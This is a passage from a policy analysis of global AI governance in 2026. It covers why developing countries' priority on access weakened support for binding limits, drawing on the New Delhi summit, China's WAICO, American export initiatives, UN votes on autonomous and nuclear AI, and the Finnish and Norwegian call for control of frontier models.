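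*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to turn them into binding law that would prevent unacceptable risks. Human rights groups were harsher. *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (JURIST, 2026) described calls for transparency obligations and independent oversight, and warned that biased systems could do irreparable harm to communities that already face discrimination in India. The declaration does not mention human rights, whereas the Bletchley signatories had recognised that their protection needed to be addressed, and the Paris signatories had included it in a call for global reflection. The loss therefore extended beyond frontier risk to a subject on which the G77 had asked for more.

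The South Centre was much more pleased. In a May 2026 policy brief, it said the summit had shown how developing countries' needs could be at the heart of the global AI agenda. It also recognised that the declaration's language was "aspirational" and looked to the UN to develop it further. It was praising the choice of subjects and the access that people from developing countries had to the discussions, so its view is compatible with Russell's request for binding rules.

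Safety remained a subject for panels and technical projects, but it dropped out of the text that governments endorsed. The text matters more for binding limits. A diplomat proposing a rule on self-replicating systems could quote the Seoul ministers in support, but could not find similar support in the New Delhi text.

### Who caused the shift

Developing countries' priorities explain much of what happened in New Delhi but much less of what happened in Paris. India may have influenced the Paris statement as co-host, and the priority on accessibility suited many of the signatories. But developing countries made up a smaller share of the signatories in Paris than at any of the other three summits. Eight of those that signed in Paris had also signed both earlier warnings about catastrophic risk. The Seoul ministerial statement had already covered both risk thresholds and capacity-building, so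 the Paris statement could have added access without dropping the warning.

France had its own reasons to move attention away from catastrophic risk. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI, and France is home to Mistral, a leading European developer of open-weight models. A government trying to attract data centres would rather not spend a summit warning about the dangers of AI. Transformer wrote that India was following France in treating the summit as a trade show.

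The change of government in Washington probably mattered at least as much. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and Vance used his speech there to dismiss "hand-wringing about safety". France may have left out catastrophic risk in the hope of an American signature, but the United States did not sign. Britain and the United States also dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own AI institutes, and developing countries had no part in either decision. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit, and in June the United States replaced "safety" with "standards and innovation" in the name of its institute.

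India's responsibility is clearest for the wording of the New Delhi declaration. In December, Krishnan had announced the move away from safety, and the word "safety" was already missing from a revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final text is almost identical to that draft, so the word was not dropped in last-minute bargaining at the summit. An earlier draft could have been worded differently, and the document does not identify which governments asked for changes.

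However, the declaration leaves out the UN, finance and technology transfer, which a host that simply wanted to advance the G77's programme would have included. These omissions suit the United States better than the G77. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still signed. Brookings thought this might be because the declaration repeatedly refers to voluntary and non-binding measures. India therefore seems to have kept the general theme of access and dropped the specific demands that could have lost it American support.

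The declaration was also acceptable to the AI industry. Dawn reported that Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, thought the wide endorsement revealed an "AI-industry approved" agenda. The institute's *Reframing Impact* described every summit in the series as a struggle between the host's ambitions and the industry. Ravindran pointed out that no companies belonged to the working group on safety, which counts against the idea that they drafted its proposals. But they may not have needed to, because India wanted investment and rapid adoption and the companies wanted customers, so both had reason to prefer voluntary measures. It is therefore hard to tell how much the industry influenced a government that already agreed with it.

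India also wanted as many signatures as possible. Its government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more, according to the Oman Observer. France had published its statement without the United States or Britain, and India could have done the same with a text that named severe risks or promised money for capacity-building. Such a text would have had fewer supporters, probably not including the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

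## What China and the United States offered developing countries

China and the United States offered developing countries training, computing equipment, models and investment. These were more tangible than the benefits of joining a ban on dangerous AI, which would place an obligation on a government in return for protection from harms that may never reach it. Many governments wanted them more than rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

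### The two resolutions of 2024

In 2024 a developing country could support both safety and access at the UN. The American resolution, 78/265, combined a promise to close the AI divide with a call on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The call was a rough limit on use, but it named no particular use and left each government to judge its own systems. The resolution covered only civilian AI and did not restrict how capable a model could be.

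On 1 July 2024, the Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building, 78/311, in which states also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Poor countries might hope that this would make equipment cheaper. China had its own interest in it, because American export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips.

The United States and China each supported the other's resolution. The American resolution had 124 sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140, so at least 70 of the UN's 193 members must have sponsored both. Non-binding wording made it easy to sponsor both, but these governments saw no conflict between a rule against abusive systems and a request for help.

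### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China then built an institution around capacity-building, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day President Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month.

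*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists these 37 members. It comes from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Apart from China, Russia and three European countries, the members are all in Asia, Africa, or Latin America and the Caribbean. Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa joined, but India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Egypt and Mexico are not on the list. A Chinese science exchange centre estimated that the members have nearly half the world's population, though roughly two fifths of those people live in China.

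Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO's members aim to make AI available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, narrow the AI divide, and address AI's risks together. The second aim closely resembles the request about business in China's 2024 resolution. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, cooperating on capacity-building, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Like the UN's two new bodies, it deals only with civilian AI.

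A Council of all members decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two thirds of those present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend for a meeting to be held. With 38 members, the number China gave in November, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a vote.

The agreement sets out how WAICO will be funded but not how it will spend the money. Members owe annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may take their level of development into account. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and WAICO can earn income from joint projects. None of these provisions obliges China to finance a data centre in Zambia or Laos. WAICO therefore looks more like a membership body that arranges training and contacts than like the Global Fund for AI that the G77 wanted.

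The members share a general aim of addressing safety risks, but the purposes and functions that Magliveras lists include no prohibitions, thresholds or inspections. China made this part of its case for joining. According to the official account that 孙 and 周 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

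Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce legally binding principles, which might influence the UN's work. The agreement allows for this, since aligning governance rules is one of WAICO's functions and a vote can settle disagreements. But an organisation that recruits members by promising few constraints would have trouble imposing a ban on them, and its rules would not bind the United States.

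### China's position on frontier limits

China was more willing than the United States to discuss frontier risks in an international text. It hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, published by Jiemian, gives the conference's conclusions and says that AI should always remain under human control. It says leading companies should do their research prudently, build guardrails into large language models and guard against systemic risks. It also says AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, must have clear limits on what they may decide. Finally, it calls for a worldwide system for responding to emergencies in which terrorists or organised criminals misuse AI.

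A diplomat could turn several of these points into red lines. The point about keeping AI under human control, for instance, largely overlaps with the Global Call's suggested rules on self-replication and on systems that people cannot shut down. However, the chair set no threshold and proposed no ban, and a chair's statement does not need any other government's agreement. Most of the statement's 15 points concern subjects such as industry, data, energy, skills and trade. In one, the chair urges countries to keep implementing China's 2024 resolution.

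Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, made a similar argument in the Security Council in September. Fu warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and China asked for more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Each government would decide how strict that oversight should be.

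Some guests in Shanghai wanted even these rules to wait. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Enkhbayar no longer speaks for a government, and Mongolia is not on the list of WAICO members, but his remark is one of the clearest statements that access is more important than rules and should come first.

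### The pull of open-weight models

China's most useful offer was the many capable open-weight models its companies have released. They do not depend on WAICO, and a hospital or ministry abroad can use them without its government signing any agreement.

At a forum in Cairo in September 2026, Mohamed ElGabry, who directs a disaster research centre in Egypt, said that open Chinese models made it easier for developing countries to use AI. Gustavo Lema of the Latin American Council of Social Sciences, also at the forum, said countries in Latin America were already using Chinese tools to deal with climate change and improve production, according to Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026). Chinese state media selected these comments, so they are evidence that some people value the models, but not of how many do.

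China's offer of open models would conflict with a ban on releasing powerful ones. In Shanghai, the chair encouraged open-source development "in a responsible manner" while respecting companies' independent choices. In practice, this lets companies release powerful models or stop releasing them.

### American exports and the refusal of international controls

The United States proposed international principles in 2024. But in the Security Council in September 2026, it opposed any push towards international controls and described itself as the leader in frontier superintelligence, The News International reported. It had been less blunt at the Geneva Dialogue in July, where Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

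American policy at home was similar. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to frontier models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Developing countries that wanted limits on American companies therefore could not expect Washington to impose them on its own, at least through licences.

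The United States instead offered American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications for fields such as health and farming. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated purpose was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The order reserved nothing for poor countries, and companies have the most reason to propose projects for customers who can pay.

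A second American initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Its membership grew to 24 at its summit in June 2026, when ten partners joined, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. At the same summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which favours a pro-growth approach to AI.

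Pax Silica's funding was small and narrowly targeted. In July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Together they would total at most $150 million, or 5% of the $3 billion target for the UN's proposed Global Fund. The money would go towards a system for certifying and speeding up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The system might help Panama's trade, but the money would not pay for training health workers or renting computing power for a university.

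### Whether accepting an offer meant keeping quiet

Kazakhstan accepted both offers. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and three weeks later its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). None of the other nine partners that joined Pax Silica that month appears on the list of WAICO members. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai and offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana (Bland, *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting*, 2026).

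Tokayev told the conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the decision to Kazakhstan's need for technology from both powers and its wish for a say in the rules. Kazakhstan could bargain more easily than most countries because it has minerals that both powers want.

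In October, Kazakhstan also signed a declaration on human oversight of AI at work (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Signs Declaration on Human Oversight of AI at Work*). It was therefore willing to endorse some restraint on how employers use AI. But these agreements concern access, supply chains and workplaces, so they did not require Kazakhstan to take a position on frontier systems. They are good evidence that a country can deal with both China and the United States, though they provide little evidence on whether either supplier expects its partners to stay silent about limits on frontier AI.

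Some founding members of WAICO have also supported controls on advanced AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed the WAICO agreement in person. Ten weeks later, he called for human control over AI's future capabilities in a speech to the Security Council. In the same speech, he described WAICO as a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all", Geo News reported. Kenya and South Africa, two other founding members, signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for testing frontier models before deployment.

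Some of America's partners were also active in UN talks on AI. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva.

These countries did not have to stay silent on AI governance to get access, but they may have risked little by speaking up. Dar's complaint about restrictions that hold latecomers back suited China, which makes the same complaint, and the appeal did not legally bind the countries that signed it. Dar did not ask for a ban on releasing powerful open-weight models. A WAICO member that did would risk more, because it would be challenging its supplier's main export.

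### Promises and deliveries

Much of what the two powers offered had not arrived by late 2026. WAICO's agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it, in November, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, so two more ratifications were still needed. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, described the 5,000 training places in the table as one of the main outcomes of the Shanghai conference.

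| Offer | What developing countries would get | Position in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2024 resolution | Cooperation on capacity-building | Adopted, but non-binding and without a fund |
| WAICO | Training, joint research and contacts with suppliers | 38 founding members; China the first to ratify; organisation still being set up |
| Chinese training scheme | 5,000 specialised places | Announced in July |
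| Chinese open-weight models | Models to download and adapt | Available and in use |
| Pax Silica | More secure supply chains and business opportunities | 24 signatories to a non-binding declaration |
| Pax Fund | Faster, certified shipments | Bids invited in July; trial planned in Panama |

Open-weight models are the clearest example of an offer that has been delivered. ElGabry's centre in Egypt and Fudan University in Shanghai have also jointly developed remote-sensing technology and a research platform for disaster warnings. Egypt is not on the list of WAICO members, so at least some Chinese cooperation does not depend on joining. At the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects in more than 20 countries. The collection may be accurate, but it comes from the supplier and covers only successes, so it gives little idea of how often such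 projects fail.

### Dependence on a supplier

Some critics think these offers would leave developing countries dependent instead of excluded. Essam Sharaf, a former prime minister of Egypt, told the Cairo forum that AI could make developing countries more reliant on outsiders for software, data, computing power and knowledge, and so create a new divide between North and South. He proposed that these countries train people together and build applications in their own languages. His warning appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in an article promoting cooperation with China.

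Dependence can come from how suppliers design their offers. An American package that combines chips, cloud services and models may be convenient to buy, but replacing one part could mean replacing several. WAICO could have a similar effect if its members adopt technical standards based on Chinese products, because those products would then be the easiest to add later. SESEC compared WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and thought it an open question whether members would adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

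Dependence also exposed foreign users to the restrictions that the United States briefly placed on its advanced models in 2026. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings commentary with Tanner and others, argued in a separate article that the embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI.

Open-weight models protect a user from such an embargo, but the user still needs chips and somewhere to run the model. In the statement Lean reported, Southern civil society networks pointed out that even open-source models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution, and that a few corporations control the underlying computing power. They called for a global public computing facility partly for these reasons. WAICO's listed functions and the Pax Fund's stated uses do not include one.

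## AI prohibitions that developing countries supported

Developing countries wanted much of what China and the United States were offering, but many of them also supported bans on some uses of AI. Each year from 2023 to 2026, most of them voted for UN resolutions that led towards limits on autonomous weapons. In 2021 all of UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring. A general dislike of AI bans therefore cannot explain why there is no agreement on red lines. These votes and texts are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because they mostly concern weapons and policing and hardly affect the AI that these countries want for clinics, farms and schools.

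### The votes on autonomous weapons

At the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a further human decision. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons a decade later.

A group of states from several regions drafted the UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations. The resolution went first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every UN member a vote. Egypt's representative voted in favour and said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

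None of the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons banned these weapons. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 they set up talks in New York open to every UN member, and in 2025 they urged the older talks in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
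| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In 2026, 163 states voted for the UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total changes from vote to vote partly because delegations miss some votes. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the Assembly's total in 2024 was five higher than the committee's because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added yes votes. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the result a record.

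The United Nations published the 2025 committee vote country by country. The regional totals below use the same definition of developing countries as the summit counts, so they include China and leave out Türkiye and the former Soviet republics.

| Region | In favour | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
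| Developing Asia | 28 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pacific islands | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All developing countries | 106 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All other countries | 50 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Of the developing countries that voted, 94% were in favour, compared with 89% of the rest. The difference is too small to call this a cause particular to developing countries, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are unusually reluctant to restrict AI.

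Voting yes required little of governments, however, since the resolutions were not binding and few developing countries were building such weapons. Fewer governments supported more demanding steps. Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted just over 70 that accepted the draft from Geneva as a basis for negotiations. Only 42 joined a statement by Brazil in September 2025 that they were ready to begin them. All three groups include rich countries.

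Some of this drop occurs because more than 60 UN members have not joined the convention under which the Geneva talks take place. Even so, fewer governments would probably sign a treaty than the Assembly votes suggest.

### India and other exceptions

India voted against the first resolution in 2023. Two years later it voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on two of its operative paragraphs, which set out what states want done. India has long argued that a binding treaty would be premature and that the subject should be handled in Geneva, where any state can block a decision. It also has a very large army and two nuclear-armed neighbours with which it has fought wars. A wish to keep its military options open explains this record better than a concern about access to AI.

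North Korea was the only developing country to vote against the 2025 resolution in committee. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Nicaragua and Burundi abstained. China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. Argentina also voted against one of the paragraphs on which India abstained. That vote fits President Javier Milei's general opposition to regulating AI, although the resolution concerned weapons and his objection was mainly about markets.

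Burundi and Nicaragua have no AI weapons industry to protect, so their good relations with Russia are a likelier reason for their abstentions. Mali and Niger voted against the 2023 resolution in committee, when both had military governments that were turning away from the West, but voted in favour in 2025. Alliances probably explain some of the exceptions, and a few of the yes votes may also have had little to do with AI.

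### Regional calls for a treaty

Three regional declarations are better evidence than the Assembly votes, because the governments behind them asked for binding rules. At a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states agreed on the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) made a similar declaration that September after a meeting in Trinidad and Tobago, and members of the West African bloc ECOWAS did so in April 2024 in the Freetown Communiqué.

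These governments acted without waiting for a crisis or for the Geneva talks to produce a draft they could endorse. Many have good reason to fear weapons made elsewhere. Caribbean states manufacture almost no firearms, yet smuggled guns account for much of their violent crime. Several West African armies are fighting insurgents who already use small commercial drones.

The declarations also committed the governments to very little. None of the three regions has a major producer of autonomous weapons, so a treaty would mainly stop their armies from buying them in future. That could still become a real sacrifice, because a poor army might reasonably see cheap autonomous drones as its best chance against a richer one. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine.

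### The Geneva talks at the end of 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2023 its members agreed to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Members decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch says a few major military powers have repeatedly used that rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

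The Netherlands chaired the drafting of a text defining lethal autonomous weapons from 2024. Nearly 130 countries agreed on the text in early September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Mexico and Panama then joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing that negotiations begin.

The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates met informally all week. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

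The outcome does not commit any country to a binding treaty. Deen reports that the strongest resistance came mostly from the United States and Russia, while campaigners quoted by the Associated Press (2026) put most of the blame on Russia. The consensus rule makes it hard to know how many other governments would have objected, because a government with doubts can stay silent if it expects Russia to object anyway. India's earlier position suggests that it could have been one such government.

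This is still the clearest case of developing countries asking for a binding limit on AI and not getting one. Most wanted to move forward, but powerful countries blocked them. Rauf thinks the governments most committed to a treaty may take it to another forum if the next two years produce nothing. Supporters of a cluster munitions ban did that in 2007 through the Oslo Process, a set of talks that Norway started outside the UN, and they had a treaty the following year. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

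### AI in nuclear command and control

In November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. Mexico was among the states that proposed it, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Its supporters worried that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons.

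The resolution encouraged all states to study these dangers together and called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The second request is close to the first item on the Global Call's list of red lines. The resolution is not binding and includes no way to check compliance.

The committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States, Russia and other nuclear-armed states voted against it. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained, citing the need to balance AI's opportunities and risks.

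At least 58 developing countries must have voted in favour, because only 60 UN members are outside the group and three of those, the United States, Russia and Japan, did not support the resolution. The real number is probably much higher, since countries under American nuclear protection seldom support nuclear resolutions that the United States opposes. In the same session, South Africa proposed a resolution on the ethical case for a world without nuclear weapons. Developing countries cast 111 of the 127 votes in favour, according to the UN roll call, and Argentina was the only one to vote against. China, India, North Korea and Pakistan, the four developing countries with nuclear weapons, all abstained.

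Developing countries without nuclear weapons have pressed the nuclear powers to disarm for more than half a century, and AI gave them a new reason. Their votes on nuclear command are therefore good evidence that they will support a limit on what nuclear powers do with AI, but not that they had weighed the merits of AI red lines in general.

The United States voted no even though it had agreed with China in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Its explanation of another vote that day suggests that it was wary of global governance. The committee also approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi and North Korea the only developing countries opposed. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but this time it warned of a path towards "a global governance regime", according to Klare.

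Pakistan called for a second ban on 25 November 2026, when its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that states must never use AI to target another country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, Geo News reported. Even with humans in charge of a launch, an AI-assisted cyberattack could blind a government during a crisis, and its leaders might then launch early for fear of losing the ability to launch at all.

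The proposal also suits Pakistan's interests, because Pakistan has a small arsenal and a richer, technically stronger rival, and so has more to fear from such attacks than its rival does. This does not make it a bad rule, as countries usually propose arms control when they expect to benefit from it.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They agreed that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" and, in the same paragraph, that a human should make the final decision where life and death are at stake. The Recommendation also applies to a developing country's own police, whereas weapons resolutions mostly restrict other countries' armed forces.

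UNESCO's members included nearly every developing country, as well as China, whose government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The United States took no part in the decision because it had left at the end of 2018 and had not yet rejoined.

Governments could easily accept the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance in UNESCO's recommendation because it would rarely force them to change anything. The recommendation is not a treaty, and although members report on what they have done about it, they face no penalty for doing nothing. It also does not define either term, so an interior ministry that has bought thousands of cameras with face recognition can describe them as a crime-fighting measure and keep using them.

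The recommendation is good evidence that developing countries do not object in principle to declaring specific uses of AI unacceptable, but it provides almost no evidence that they would accept inspections. A binding version would be much harder for them to support than a treaty on autonomous weapons, because many of them already use the technology it would restrict.

### What civil society asked of the Global Dialogue

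Campaigners in developing countries wanted more than their governments did. In April 2026 the Global South Alliance, a network of civil society groups, told the organisers of the Global Dialogue that agreed definitions of red lines would be a critical outcome of the first meeting. It also wanted governments to work out how to implement moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

The Alliance's four priority topics for the Dialogue were safe and trustworthy AI, AI's wider implications, compatibility between countries' rules, and human rights. It left out capacity-building, whereas the South Centre had included capacity-building and left out safe AI. The two lists are evidence that organisations from the same part of the world disagreed about priorities. The Alliance did not reject the access agenda, since elsewhere in its answers it asked for better financing and suggested building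 on the proposed Global Fund for AI.

It supported red lines on the grounds that companies might test experimental AI in countries without regulation. It called this "ethics dumping", a term researchers use for moving studies abroad to avoid ethical rules at home. A global ban would remove the incentive, whereas a national ban might just send the company to a neighbouring country. Better access to AI would not solve this problem and could make it worse by bringing more untested systems into countries that could not check them.

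The Alliance was much less interested in frontier risk. It asked the Dialogue to move beyond earlier summits' narrow focus on "AI safety", and thought AI governance should start from harms people already experience, such as exploitative data work, rather than hypothetical future ones. It described red lines as limits on applications and practices, and did not mention limits on what models can do.

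Five coalitions, including the Alliance, went further after the Dialogue. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they urged the co-chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria in their summary and to give examples. They suggested:

- mass surveillance using biometric data
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force or make targeting decisions without meaningful human control
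- AI systems that meaningfully enhance chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The coalitions based their request on the human rights passage in the General Assembly's first AI resolution of 2024. Some of their examples also draw on older UN texts. But the Assembly had limited the Dialogue to civilian AI, so the co-chairs could not easily take up the example about lethal force.

The last item on the list, on biological weapons, differs from the others because it concerns what a system can do. Some groups in the Global South were therefore willing to sign a request for something close to a capability limit. But the report is a joint text, and not all five coalitions are specifically Southern. One group may have cared a great deal about biological weapons while others accepted the item in exchange for including their own.

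### Why these limits attracted support

Most of these limits forbid armies, police forces or companies from using AI in certain ways, but do not restrict civilian development. A country could follow all of them and still train a language model, download a Chinese one or rent American computing power, so the lock-in argument has little force against such rules. In 2019, the members of the weapons convention agreed that any measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of the technology.

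Developing countries' support for bans seems to depend only partly on whether somebody else has to obey them. That explanation fits the nuclear resolution very well, and most of the votes on autonomous weapons. It doesn't explain the lack of strong support for a ceiling on frontier models, which would at first restrict only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. It also doesn't fit the UNESCO text, which covers uses that are common in developing countries.

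A better explanation is that these governments support a ban when it does not threaten anything they want. Few of them hope to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, and most of the remaining 120 or more have no nuclear weapons. Many do hope to build services on powerful open-weight models or eventually have a national AI company, and a limit on frontier AI could affect both. They did want surveillance technology, and accepted only an unenforceable rule on its use.

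India's record is consistent with this. It opposed or hesitated over limits on weapons it might want, and it defended each nation's right to develop its own models. The abstentions by Burundi and Nicaragua are consistent with it only if good relations with Moscow count as something they wanted.

Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would ban states from developing and producing the prohibited weapons as well as using them. The regional declarations therefore pointed towards a limit on building certain systems, which governments in Africa and Latin America accepted in principle. They could accept it because a weapon is a specific product, and banning it doesn't restrict the rest of AI. Banning a general-purpose model could also block legitimate uses, since the model that helps a chemist design a nerve agent may also help a farmer choose a pesticide.

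The biological weapons item in the civil society list is narrow in the same way as a weapons ban. If the explanation is right, a rule against models that give serious help with biological weapons should attract many of the governments that voted for the autonomous weapons resolutions, as long as ordinary medical and agricultural models stayed legal. A rule against releasing any open-weight model above a set capability level should attract far fewer.

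## How much the priority on access weakened support for binding limits

The last step in the argument is that doubts about limits led to a lack of support for them. This is hard to test because governments had no binding text on frontier AI to accept or refuse. However, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a non-binding appeal in September 2026, and nine governments signed a non-binding declaration in Paris that November. Neither text contains a red line, but the signatures give a rough measure of which governments wanted more control over frontier AI.

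### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on the same subject. The text is about 250 words long and appears in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories make three requests:

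1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds.

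None of these is a ban. The leaders wanted mandatory testing, but they asked companies for it and did not mention a law or treaty that would compel them. Crossing a capability threshold would lead to a meeting at which states could decide to do nothing. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduced a Norwegian news agency's summary that made the institution sound stricter, in which it would summon states that cross set limits. The Jakarta Post's report that leaders of more than 20 countries wanted binding safety measures probably refers to this appeal, which is not binding.

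According to its organisers, the Global Call for AI Red Lines has 11 former heads of state and ministers among its supporters. All 22 signatories of the September call were in office, and they asked for testing and standards but not a ban. This may be because serving leaders, unlike former ones, would have to negotiate a ban and defend it to a national AI industry.

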